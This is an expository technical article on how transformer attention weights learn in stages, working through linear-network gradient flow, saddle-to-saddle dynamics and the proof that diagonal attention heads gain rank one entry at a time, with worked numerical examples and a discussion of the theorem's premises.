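# Stagewise learning and gradual rank growth in transformer attention weights

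## Background: attention weights, and why a small start can make learning stepwise

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of error. In stagewise learning, the loss hardly changes for a long stretch, drops quickly, and then hardly changes again. Each plateau and the drop that ends it make up a stage. Researchers have derived this pattern from the equations of training for some simplified networks whose weights start very close to zero. In these networks, each stage adds one component to what the network computes.

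Transformers are the networks behind today's large language models and many image classifiers, and attention is the part that moves information between words or image patches. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* that attention weights also learn in stages, with the difference between the trained and starting weights gradually gaining rank, roughly a count of independent components. They proved this for a simplified transformer with very small starting weights and reported similar behaviour in ordinary ones. To judge how far the theory explains ordinary transformers, we need to know what the matrices in an attention head do and why a small start should produce steps.

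### The attention head and its two products

A transformer represents each token (a piece of text, or a patch of an image) as a vector of d numbers. Stack the vectors of n tokens as the rows of a matrix X. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices: W_Q for queries, W_K for keys, W_V for values and W_O for the output. Each has d rows and d′ columns, where the head dimension d′ is usually much smaller than d. The head computes

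softmax( X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d′ ) X W_V W_Oᵀ

Here ᵀ marks the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The innermost part compares tokens by taking the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, which gives a score. The softmax turns token i's row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses them to average the values of all tokens. W_Oᵀ maps this average back into the d-dimensional space, where the layer adds it to token i's vector. The division by √d′ comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Without it, scores tend to grow with the head dimension and push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes. Boix-Adserà and colleagues leave the factor out and write the key matrix first. Neither choice affects rank, since rescaling or transposing a matrix does not change its rank.

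The four matrices enter the formula only in pairs. The query-key product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines where the head attends, and the value-output product, W_V W_Oᵀ, determines what it writes from the positions it attends to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) built its method for reverse-engineering small transformers on this separation and named the two parts the QK and OV circuits. It also makes sense to measure the products rather than the individual matrices, because many pairs of matrices give the same product. For example, doubling W_Q and halving W_K does not change the head's behaviour.

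Real code never multiplies the products out, because doing so would be horribly inefficient, as Elhage and colleagues remark. Training therefore adjusts the four factors and changes the products only through them. The theory of stages depends on this, because training changes a product of two adjustable matrices quite differently from how it changes a single adjustable matrix.

### Rank, gradient flow and saddle points

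Any matrix rotates or reflects space, stretches it along perpendicular axes, and then rotates or reflects it again. The stretch factors are its singular values. Its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has singular values 3 and 1, so its rank is 2. If the second entry were zero, the rank would be 1. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 512 numbers per token and heads of dimension 128, so each query-key product was a 512 by 512 matrix with rank at most 128.

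Exact rank is too strict a measure for trained weights. If the second diagonal entry is 0.001 instead of 1, the rank is still 2, although the matrix acts almost as if it had one component. The stable rank is a smoother measure, defined as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 2 for entries 3 and 3, 10/9 (about 1.11) for 3 and 1, and barely above 1 for 3 and 0.001. In a plot of stable rank, a second component a third as strong as the leading one therefore adds only 1/9.

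The product of two randomly filled matrices W_Q and W_K already has the highest possible rank before training. Growth of rank can therefore only refer to the learned change, which is the current product minus the initial one.

Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss and moves the weights a small step against it. Gradient flow is the continuous-time limit as the steps become very small. It follows the equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights and L is the loss. For example, if the loss is w²/2, gradient flow gives w(t) = w(0)e^(−t). At t = 1, w has shrunk to 37% of its starting value, compared with 35% after ten gradient descent steps of size 0.1. Theorists prefer gradient flow because they can sometimes solve the differential equation exactly.

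A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. The loss ½(1 − pq)², with two weights p and q, has a saddle point at p = q = 0, where the loss is 0.5. Moving to p = q = 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.490, while moving to p = 0.1 and q = −0.1 raises it to 0.510. The gradient is small near a saddle point, so training leaves it slowly.

The initialization scale α is the typical size of the random starting weights. In the loss just described, a small α, such as 0.001, puts these weights very close to the saddle at zero.

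### A two-layer linear network, worked through

The simplest network that multiplies two weight matrices computes W₂W₁x from an input x. It has no nonlinearity, so a single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes the path of training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved for this path in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

Suppose the inputs are whitened, which means uncorrelated and of equal variance. Everything the network can learn from the data then sits in one matrix Σ, the correlations between inputs and desired outputs. Up to a constant, the loss is half the squared distance between Σ and W₂W₁. Gradient flow on this loss reads

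dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Each layer's speed contains the other layer as a factor. If both are tiny, both barely move, however large the error is.

Now split Σ into its modes. A mode pairs one input direction with one output direction, and its strength s is a singular value of Σ. Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that line up with these directions, so that the modes do not interfere with each other. What remains of each mode is one weight p in the first layer and one weight q in the second:

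dp/dt = q(s − pq)

dq/dt = p(s − pq)

The quantity p² − q² stays constant, because its two contributions to the rate of change cancel. Weights that start equal therefore remain equal, and the name for this condition is balance. Write a = pq for the strength the network has learned so far. Then da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a), which under balance becomes

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of a population that grows until it exhausts its resources. From a starting value a₀ the solution is

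a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

and the mode reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

In this example, two modes have strengths 3 and 1, and all four weights start at 0.001, so a₀ = 10⁻⁶ for both modes. The strong mode reaches half strength at about t = 2.5 and the weak one at about t = 6.9. The last column gives the loss, which is ½(3 − a)² for the strong mode plus ½(1 − a)² for the weak one.

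| Time | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.022 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.140 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.546 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.899 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.998 | 0.00 |

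The loss stays near 5 until almost t = 2, drops by a factor of ten within one unit of time, stays near 0.5 for a while, and then drops again. Over the same period, the matrix W₂W₁ goes from nearly zero to nearly rank one, and then to rank two.

The middle plateau lies near a saddle point, where both strong-mode weights are √3 and both weak-mode weights are zero. The gradient there is zero and the loss is exactly 0.5, but the loss would fall if the two weak-mode weights grew together. Training never reaches this point. It comes closest at around t = 3.2, when the four weights are a distance of about 0.04 from the saddle, and then the weak mode's slow exponential growth moves them away. Smaller initial weights bring the path closer to the saddle.

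The plateau lengthens only like log(1/α) because a grows exponentially at first. While a is small, s − a is close to s, so a grows like a₀e^(2st) and takes a time of about ln(1/α)/s to get from α² to a size comparable to s. Making the start ten times smaller delays the strong mode by 0.77 and the weak mode by 2.3. The strong and weak modes reach half strength at 1.7 and 4.6 when α = 0.01, and at 4.8 and 13.8 when α = 10⁻⁶. For any small α, rising from 10% to 90% of full strength takes the strong mode 0.73 and the weak mode 2.2. A smaller start therefore lengthens the plateaus but not the drops, which makes a plot of the whole run look more like a staircase.

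*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) made that impression precise with a limit theorem. If time is measured in units of log(1/α), each mode's curve approaches a step function as α shrinks to zero, with a jump at 1/s (here 1/3 and 1). Between jumps, the network stays at the best solution of a given rank. The paper also weakened the requirement of whitened inputs and extended the result from gradient flow to gradient descent with small finite steps.

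Stepwise learning needs a product of matrices as well as a small start, as a comparison with a single-layer model shows. With one matrix W in place of the product, and whitened inputs, gradient flow is dW/dt = Σ − W. From a start near zero, a mode with final strength s grows as s(1 − e^(−t)), so the strong and weak modes both reach half their final strength at t = 0.69, and neither has a plateau. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) describes the path of such a model as a straight line from the start to the solution.

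The time to leave the saddle at zero depends logarithmically on α only for products of two factors. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) found in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that with L layers, for L above 2, this time grows like α^(−(L−2)). For example, when each of three layers has the same single weight w, that weight grows at a rate proportional to w², so from α = 0.001 it needs a time of order 1,000 to reach ordinary size, compared with about 7 in two layers (for a mode of strength 1).

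### From the aligned start to a random one

The worked example assumed starting weights that were both balanced and aligned with the data. Random weights are neither, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that balance is a specific assumption that a random Gaussian start does not satisfy. How much does this matter when α is small?

A random start has an imbalance p² − q² of order α². Gradient flow keeps it at that order, so the imbalance becomes negligible once a mode has grown to ordinary size.

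Training itself produces alignment. While all the weights are small, W₂W₁ is negligible next to Σ, so the equations are approximately linear. Each direction then grows exponentially at a rate set by its strength, and the strongest outgrows the rest. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) compares this phase to power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. By the time the dominant direction is visible, the initially random weights have become nearly rank one.

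In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) estimate how much of the weights lies outside the strongest direction when that direction reaches ordinary size. This remainder has a size of order α^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. For strengths 3 and 1 and α = 0.001, that gives 0.01. In the worked example, the weak-mode weights are close to this, at 0.012, when the strong mode reaches half strength. As s₂ approaches s₁, the exponent goes to zero and the second direction reaches ordinary size together with the first, so the two are no longer learned in separate stages.

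Early simulations supported the shortcut. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features arranged in a hierarchy. The seven modes they plotted rose in S-shaped curves close to the exact solution. A second network with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly on the same task, though they warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

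The harder question is what happens at the second plateau and after it. Li and colleagues proposed that gradient flow from a vanishing start carries out a procedure they named greedy low-rank learning. Fit the best matrix of rank one, beginning near zero. If the loss could still go down, add one tiny new component in the most promising direction and fit again with rank two, letting the old component readjust, and continue in this way until nothing more can be gained. They used the equivalence to refute a standing conjecture that a small start always leads to the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. (Their α is the starting size of the product, so their formula for the transition time, log(1/α)/(2s), agrees with the one above.)

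Jacot and colleagues followed the individual weights instead of the product and described the path as saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training passes near a series of saddle points, each corresponding to a matrix of higher rank than the last. In one experiment, a four-layer linear network, 100 units wide, learned to fill in a 10 by 10 matrix of rank 3, and its loss showed three plateaus.

They proved only the first step, from the saddle at zero to a saddle of rank one, and conjectured the rest. Their guarantee for that step holds with probability 1 for networks of up to three layers and with probability at least one half for deeper ones. A random start almost surely avoids the bad directions around the first saddle, but the proof does not rule out training arriving at the second saddle along a bad direction, from which it would not escape as expected. By their reading, Li and colleagues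 had also proved only the first step and assumed that this problem does not arise in the later ones.

Progress since then has been piecemeal. According to the literature review in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026), a 2023 proof by Jikai Jin and colleagues tracks every rank-learning phase up to the target rank in matrix sensing, the task of recovering a matrix from a set of linear measurements. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) reports that earlier complete and rigorous accounts dealt only with particular models with linear activations. The paper adds an account of a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and set negative ones to zero, for data points at right angles to one another. The theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues applies to attention itself, but it requires diagonal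 weight matrices and explicit assumptions about how training behaves at each saddle.

### Why large starting weights give a smooth curve

The equations for p and q also cover the opposite case. Drop the assumption that p equals q and write λ for the constant p² − q². Since (p² + q²)² = λ² + 4a², the learned strength obeys

da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) (s − a)

With λ = 0 this is the logistic equation again. When |λ| is much larger than s, the square root stays close to |λ| throughout training, so the remaining error s − a shrinks exponentially from the start, at the same rate in every mode. If both modes of the example start at p = 10 and q = 0, then λ = 100. The strong and weak modes both reach half strength at about t = 0.007, and the loss falls in one smooth curve.

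Once the network has learned the strong mode, that mode's q has gone from 0 to 0.3 and its p from 10 to 10.0045. The weights have barely moved relative to their size, and the network has behaved throughout like its linear approximation around the starting point. Researchers usually call this lazy training, after *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), and contrast it with a rich regime, in which the network's internal representations change substantially.

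λ measures a difference between layers, so the overall size of the weights cannot be the only thing that counts. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the full matrix version of the problem for starts in which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals λ times the identity matrix. Their solutions run continuously from rich to lazy as the relative scale of the two layers changes. They also proved that a common recipe for starting weights, LeCun initialization, approaches a start of this kind as the network gets wider, and they point to earlier findings that unequal layers can cause lazy learning even when the weights are small overall. Large weights that are balanced remove the first plateau by a simpler route: the S-shaped curve begins partway up.

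Jacot and colleagues explained the contrast geometrically. They let the width w of a deep linear network grow and set the variance of the starting weights to w^(−γ). When γ is below 1, the starting weights are comparatively large, and the network begins very close to a solution with minimal loss and far from every saddle. The loss then falls exponentially (for a strictly convex error measure), and training is not biased toward low rank. When γ is above 1, the network begins close to a saddle and far from any solution with minimal loss.

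The size of the starting weights affects the solution a network learns as well as the shape of its training curve. In one test, Jacot and colleagues trained networks to recover a 30 by 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. Networks with large starting weights produced matrices of almost full rank, and their error on the hidden entries was about as high as that from guessing zero everywhere, or higher. With small starting weights, the error on the hidden entries approached zero. But training takes longer, because the plateaus grow without limit as the starting weights shrink.

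Transformers in practice start at neither extreme, so researchers have looked at the learned change instead of the weights. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InRank*, proved that in a linear network with aligned starting weights, the change in each mode follows the same logistic curve with its starting value subtracted, a(t) − a₀, whatever the size of a₀. This only partly removes the need for an infinitesimal start, although *InRank* presents it as removing that need. If a₀ is not far below s, the curve begins after its slow section and no plateau appears, and the paper's own argument for learning the modes one after another requires s to be much larger than a₀. Subtracting the start solves the measurement problem that random matrices already have full rank, but separate stages still depend on a start that is small relative to the strengths the network has to learn.

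### Three claims that need separate evidence

In the worked example, three things happen together: the loss falls in steps, training passes near saddle points, and the rank of the learned change grows. In larger networks these can occur separately, so observing one does not establish the others.

Steps in the loss are the easiest to observe because they require only a training curve, but they don't always show how many components the network learns or whether it learns them in order. If the strengths are 3 and 2.5 instead of 3 and 1, with the same start, the half-strength times are 2.5 and 2.9. The gap between them is shorter than the time either mode needs to rise, so the two drops merge into one, although the network still learns two components in order. A single drop can also occur when the network learns many components at once. Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network a task whose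 strengths were all equal, and after the initial plateau it went straight to full rank.

Whether the weights are near a saddle depends on the gradient and curvature of the loss around them, so a flat stretch of the loss curve is not enough to establish it. Training can also approach saddles without starting near one. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, the loss first fell exponentially, with no plateau, and only later went through plateaus and drops as training approached saddles. At intermediate initialization scales, they found that the weights stayed farther from the saddles and the plateaus faded, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

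Detecting rank growth requires tracking the learned change over time, because a low final rank can occur without any stages. In the lazy run with λ = 100, the two components of the learned change stay in a 3 to 1 ratio throughout training, so the stable rank is always 1.11. The run from a small start also ends at 1.11, but its stable rank is 1.00 on the middle plateau and rises only at the second drop.

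## The proof that attention with diagonal weights learns one entry at a time

Unlike the linear network of the last section, an attention head has no exact solution, because the softmax couples all its weights nonlinearly. Boix-Adserà and colleagues simplified the problem by making every attention matrix diagonal and studying the limit as the starting weights go to zero. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its non-zero entries, so gradual rank growth here means that entries leave zero one at a time.

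Similar results existed for a linear model that computes a weighted sum Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient is a product of two weights. *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) showed that the coefficients switch on one after another as α goes to zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) derived the complete path, including every saddle and jump time, under hardly any conditions on the data. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with an arbitrary smooth function of the products, which is general enough to include softmax attention, but they had to make assumptions about the path that training takes.

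### From an attention head to a list of products

Let the four matrices of a head be d by d and diagonal, with the entries of a vector w_Q on the diagonal of W_Q, and likewise for the others. The query-key product is then diagonal too, and its m-th entry is the product of the m-th query and key weights. The score between two tokens is a sum over coordinates, where the m-th term is this entry times the two tokens' values in coordinate m. The value-output product, W_V W_Oᵀ, rescales each coordinate of the averaged tokens by the corresponding diagonal entry.

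A head with 4d weights therefore depends on only 2d numbers, each a product of two weights. Collect the key and value weights of all heads and layers in one long vector u, and the matching query and output weights in a second vector v. With L layers of H heads, each vector has 2dHL entries. If training changes only the attention weights, the network's output has the form

h(x; u ⊙ v)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function h contains everything else: the softmax, the feedforward layers with their frozen weights, and the connections that add each layer's output to its input. It needs two continuous derivatives and is otherwise unrestricted. The frozen weights can have any size, since only the attention weights have to start small.

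### How a single entry leaves zero

Write gᵢ for minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uᵢvᵢ. A positive gᵢ means that raising the product would lower the loss. By the chain rule, gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = vᵢgᵢ

dvᵢ/dt = uᵢgᵢ

These are the equations for p and q from the linear network, with gᵢ in place of s − pq. Unlike s − pq, gᵢ may depend on every product in the network.

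Much of the earlier analysis survives anyway. Like p² − q², the difference uᵢ² − vᵢ² stays constant, whatever gᵢ does. Call its value cᵢ, which is of order α². Adding the two equations gives a second simplification. The sum wᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ obeys

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢgᵢ

so it grows exponentially while gᵢ is positive and shrinks exponentially while gᵢ is negative. Knowing wᵢ is enough to recover both weights:

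uᵢ = ½(wᵢ + cᵢ/wᵢ)

vᵢ = ½(wᵢ − cᵢ/wᵢ)

Relabelling weights and flipping signs where necessary makes wᵢ and cᵢ positive at the start, and wᵢ stays positive. Both weights are tiny while wᵢ is well between order α² and order 1, so an entry can leave zero in two ways. If wᵢ grows from order α to order 1, cᵢ/wᵢ becomes negligible, and the two weights end up nearly equal, with a positive product. If wᵢ shrinks from order α to order α², cᵢ/wᵢ grows to order 1, and the weights end up nearly opposite, with a negative product.

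It helps to follow the exponent of wᵢ rather than wᵢ itself. Write wᵢ = α^(bᵢ) and measure time in units of log(1/α), using the natural logarithm. In this rescaled time, bᵢ starts at 1 and falls at the rate gᵢ. The entry becomes active, meaning that its weights reach ordinary size, when bᵢ arrives at 0 (positive product) or at 2 (negative product). The time until active is therefore

Δ(i) = bᵢ/gᵢ if gᵢ is positive

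Δ(i) = (2 − bᵢ)/|gᵢ| if gᵢ is negative

and infinite if gᵢ is zero. The entry with the smallest Δ is the next to activate. (The published algorithm prints a starting value of 0 for b. The proof uses 1, and with 0 every entry with a positive gradient would activate immediately.)

In the first stage every bᵢ is 1, so the entry with the largest gradient activates first, at rescaled time T₁ = 1/|gᵢ(0)|. In real time the first plateau lasts about T₁ log(1/α). The gradients hardly change during this plateau because all the products are still close to zero. Query-key entries have zero gradient at this point, so they cannot activate first; a later section explains why.

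A short nonlinear phase follows. The winning entry is now large enough to change the loss and its gradients. The other entries are still negligible. When the winning entry becomes large, entry i has weights of order α^(1 − |gᵢ|/|g_max|), where g_max is the winning entry's gradient. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found the same power of α for the remainder in a linear network. An entry whose two weights are exactly zero would stay at zero, since each weight's speed contains the other as a factor. The winning entry and any entries that were already active therefore evolve almost as if the other attention weights were zero, and they settle at a stationary point of the loss restricted to active entries. The time this takes does not depend on α. After that, the gradients have new, nearly constant values, each bᵢ continues from where it was, and the process repeats.

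### An example with two entries

Suppose a model has two entries with initial gradients g(0) = (2, 1). Entry 1 activates at rescaled time 1/2 = 0.5. By then b₂ has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so entry 2 is halfway to activation on the logarithmic scale. Its activation time depends on its gradient after the network has learned entry 1. If the gradient is still 1, entry 2 needs another 0.5/1 = 0.5 and activates at 1.0. If learning entry 1 halves the gradient, entry 2 needs another 0.5/0.5 = 1 and activates at 1.5.

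Both cases occur in the linear model with squared error and two inputs of variance 1. Learning entry 1 alone brings its coefficient to 2, which changes the gradient of entry 2 from 1 to 1 − 2r, where r is the correlation between the inputs. The real times in the table are the rescaled times multiplied by log(1/α), which is 4.6 for α = 10⁻² and 18.4 for α = 10⁻⁸. In every row, entry 1 activates at real time 2.3 for α = 10⁻² and 9.2 for α = 10⁻⁸.

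| Correlation r | Gradient of entry 2 after entry 1 is learned | Entry 2 activates (rescaled time) | Real time, α = 10⁻² | Real time, α = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 27.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | never | never | never |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 16.1 | 64.5 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the best solution uses entry 1 alone, and training stops there. With a correlation of 0.75, the best coefficient for entry 2 is negative (about −1.14). During the first stage, the exponent for entry 2 moved in the wrong direction, from 1 to 0.5. It then has to rise from 0.5 to 2 at a rate of 0.5, which takes 3 units of rescaled time.

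For uncorrelated inputs, the logistic formula from the last section provides a check on the times from the race. When both weights of each entry start at α = 10⁻², the formula gives half-strength times of 2.48 for entry 1 and 4.61 for entry 2, while the race gives 2.30 and 4.61. For α = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 9.38 and 18.42, while the race gives 9.21 and 18.42. The race's error for entry 1 is about 0.17 in both cases, so it matters less as the plateau lengthens. The time between entry 1 reaching 90% of its final strength and entry 2 reaching 10% is only about 0.5 units at α = 10⁻², but 7.4 at α = 10⁻⁸.

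Entries can also switch off. Pesme and Flammarion give an example of a two-entry linear model whose best coefficients are −0.2 and 2. Training goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and only then to (−0.2, 2). Entry 1 first becomes positive because a positive value fits best while entry 2 is zero. Once entry 2 activates, the best value for entry 1 is negative, but entry 1 cannot turn negative in a short phase. Its exponent must first move from 0 to 2, which takes a time proportional to log(1/α), and entry 1 stays at zero until then. The number of active entries along this path is 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is why the theorem for attention states that each stage adds *at most* one entry.

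### The theorem and the idea of its proof

Alternating the race and the nonlinear phase produces stationary points θ⁰ = 0, θ¹, θ², … and rescaled activation times T₁, T₂, … at which the weights move from one point to the next. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, for any rescaled time T strictly between T_k and T_(k+1), the gradient flow weights at real time T log(1/α) converge to θᵏ as α goes to zero. Each θᵏ⁺¹ has at most one non-zero entry that was zero in θᵏ. In a diagonal transformer, each stage therefore raises the rank of at most one product, in one head of one layer, by at most one. The starting weights are zero in this limit, so the product and its learned change have the same rank.

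The theorem covers all three claims that the last section separated. The loss falls in steps because, as in the linear network, a smaller α lengthens the plateaus but not the drops. Each θᵏ that is followed by another stage is a saddle point, and the rank grows as described. However, how small α has to be depends on the time T, and the proof gives no formula for it.

The proof is by induction over the stages and tracks the distance from the active weights to θᵏ and the exponent of every entry. The hard part is showing that the active weights barely move on a plateau while the inactive ones grow. Moving the active weights a distance D from a strict minimum raises the loss by at least a constant times D², and inactive weights of size ρ can lower it by at most a constant times ρ. Since gradient flow never raises the loss, the active weights can move only a distance of order √ρ. The gradients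 therefore stay nearly constant, and the exponents change almost linearly until the next entry becomes active.

For the short phase, the proof compares the real path with an idealised one in which all the losing entries are exactly zero. The two paths start at most α^c apart, for some positive c. By Grönwall's inequality, a standard bound on how fast two solutions of the same equation can separate, the gap grows by at most a factor that does not depend on α, so it vanishes as α goes to zero. Each wᵢ also changes by at most a constant factor in this phase, which has a negligible effect on its exponent. For example, doubling a weight of 10⁻³² changes its exponent by less than 1%. The next race can therefore start from the exponents at which the last one ended.

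### A single head that learns from another

To check their premises, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained a student attention head with diagonal weights to imitate a teacher head of the same form, whose weights were random. The data were 1,000 random inputs and the teacher's outputs on them. Each input was a sequence of 10 tokens, and each token had 50 independent Gaussian coordinates. The student had 100 products in all and learned by stochastic gradient descent on squared error.

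They repeated the run with starting weights scaled by α = 0.1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻³². As α shrank, the loss curves approached a common staircase shape when plotted against rescaled time, and some steps were already visible at α = 10⁻². The diagonal entries also moved away from zero at increasingly distinct times. The plots extend to a rescaled time of 1,000, which is about 2,300 units of training time at α = 0.1 and about 73,700 at α = 10⁻³².

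This setting is favourable because the student can match the teacher exactly with finite weights, there is only one head, and only attention needs training. The experiment shows that the premises can hold at the same time in a nonlinear attention head. Each premise would need to be checked separately in other tasks and larger models.

### What the premises exclude

With diagonal weights, the query-key product can only compare a coordinate of one token with the same coordinate of another, and the value-output product cannot move information between coordinates. Ordinary heads can compare different coordinates and move information between them. Diagonal weights also let rank grow only along the coordinate axes. With full matrices, training has to find the directions of growth, and these can turn as new ones appear. Gradient flow still keeps W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K constant for full matrices, but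 the equations no longer split into one per entry.

The toy head does not test this premise, because it is also diagonal. The paper's runs with ordinary vision transformers and GPT-2, covered in a later section, drop this premise and most of the others. Proofs for full matrices are harder even without a softmax, as the partial results of Jacot and colleagues show. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the race to two-layer networks. Each inactive neuron turns toward a direction that correlates with the remaining error and accumulates a score as it turns. The first neuron whose score reaches a threshold activates, and then all active neurons adjust together. The predicted order and timing of the loss drops matched the experiments, but the paper proves that the procedure converges to gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks.

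The proof lets the initial weight scale α shrink to zero, but real starting weights have a fixed, nonzero size. How small they must be for the stages to separate depends on how similar the entries' growth rates are. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied this for a linear model in which each coefficient is a weight raised to a power N. They count two coefficients as learned in separate stages if the stronger one nearly reaches its final value before the weaker one has changed much. Suppose the stronger coefficient must reach 90% of its final value before the weaker one reaches 10% of its own, and the weaker one's final value is 1. For N = 2, the exact solution shows that the weights must start below about 0.026 if the stronger coefficient's final value is twice as large, and below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ if it is only 1.1 times as large. For N = 3 and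 a ratio of 1.1, their bounds put the threshold somewhere between 0.005 and 0.05.

Attention's products have two factors, so they belong to the demanding case. This probably explains why the toy experiment used an initialization scale as small as 10⁻³². With 100 entries, some are bound to activate at similar times, and at a practical initialization scale several would activate in what looks like a single drop in the loss.

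**A unique next entry.** The theorem requires that no two entries tie for the smallest time until active. In the toy head, the activations moved apart as α shrank, as this requires. The theorem also requires that the two weights of an entry start with different magnitudes, which holds with probability 1 for Gaussian weights. If they started equal, their product could never become negative. Another technical condition applies to entries that switch off, but none did in the toy head.

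With two or more heads in a layer, however, an exact tie is unavoidable at the start. When all the products are zero, every head attends uniformly to all the tokens available to it, so the value-output entry for coordinate m has the same gradient in each head. If that entry is the first to grow in one head, it grows in the others too. Random initialization does not break the tie, because two entries with equal gradients grow by the same factor. If one head's w starts twice as large as the other's, it is still twice as large when both reach ordinary size. Boix-Adserà and colleagues state their corollary for any number of heads, but with two or more, their uniqueness premise fails in the first stage, and the rank of several heads can grow together. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports a related pattern in trained transformers with ordinary softmax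 heads, where all the heads first learn from the same positions.

This tie is specific to products of two weights. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization*, extended the linear theory to products of three or more. With three factors, the time an entry takes to activate is a distance divided by a speed. The speed is still the size of the gradient, but the distance depends on the relative sizes of the starting weights, even as α goes to zero. Two entries with equal gradients would therefore generally activate at different times. Zhao, Wang and colleagues still had to assume that a single entry activates first at each step.

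The **strict local minima** condition requires the loss to rise by at least a constant times the squared distance when the active weights move away from each θᵏ. The printed condition omits the loss at θᵏ itself, but the proof includes it. θᵏ can still be a saddle point, because the condition concerns only the active entries, and the loss can fall if an inactive entry grows. The condition excludes flat directions, such as the one created by the interchangeable heads. As long as both heads attend uniformly, the loss depends only on the sum of their value-output entries, so shifting strength from one head to the other doesn't change it.

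The authors tested this premise on the run with α = 10⁻³². At five random moments, they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to every weight larger than 10⁻⁵ and continued training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The plotted perturbations occur at rescaled times between 373 and 942. Each time, the weights quickly returned to their original path.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, satisfies the theorem's smoothness condition but can violate this one. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, the amount by which the network's score favours the correct class. This loss falls as z grows but never reaches a minimum. If the active entries can classify every training example correctly, increasing the margins always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. The next stage then has no finite starting point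 θᵏ⁺¹.

Gissin and colleagues studied diagonal linear networks trained with exponential and logistic losses. Their experiments and an informal argument suggest that training adds entries one at a time until the active ones separate the classes. After that, the active entries keep growing, and the gradient becomes too small to bring in new ones. The early stages could therefore resemble those in the theorem even when the last one does not.

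Cross-entropy has a finite minimum when the classes overlap. If identical inputs belong to one class 75% of the time, the best score difference is log 3, or about 1.1. But squared error does not guarantee a finite minimum in attention, because a softmax can place all its weight on one token only if the scores become infinitely far apart. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that regularization could restore the premise. Weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights, would do so, but it would also reduce an entry's growth rate from |gᵢ| to |gᵢ| minus the decay coefficient, so entries with small gradients would never activate.

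**Robustness to noise.** This premise requires the active entries to reach the same θᵏ⁺¹ in the short phase even if their weights are slightly off. It excludes a path along the border between two valleys of the loss, where a tiny error would decide between two different solutions. In linear models with squared error, the loss is a convex function of the products, so there are no competing valleys and the premise is mostly unnecessary. With a softmax, competing valleys are possible. To test the premise, the α = 10⁻³² run was perturbed again, this time just after a new weight had passed 10⁻⁵, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The perturbed weights still ended at the same values as before after the nonlinear phase.

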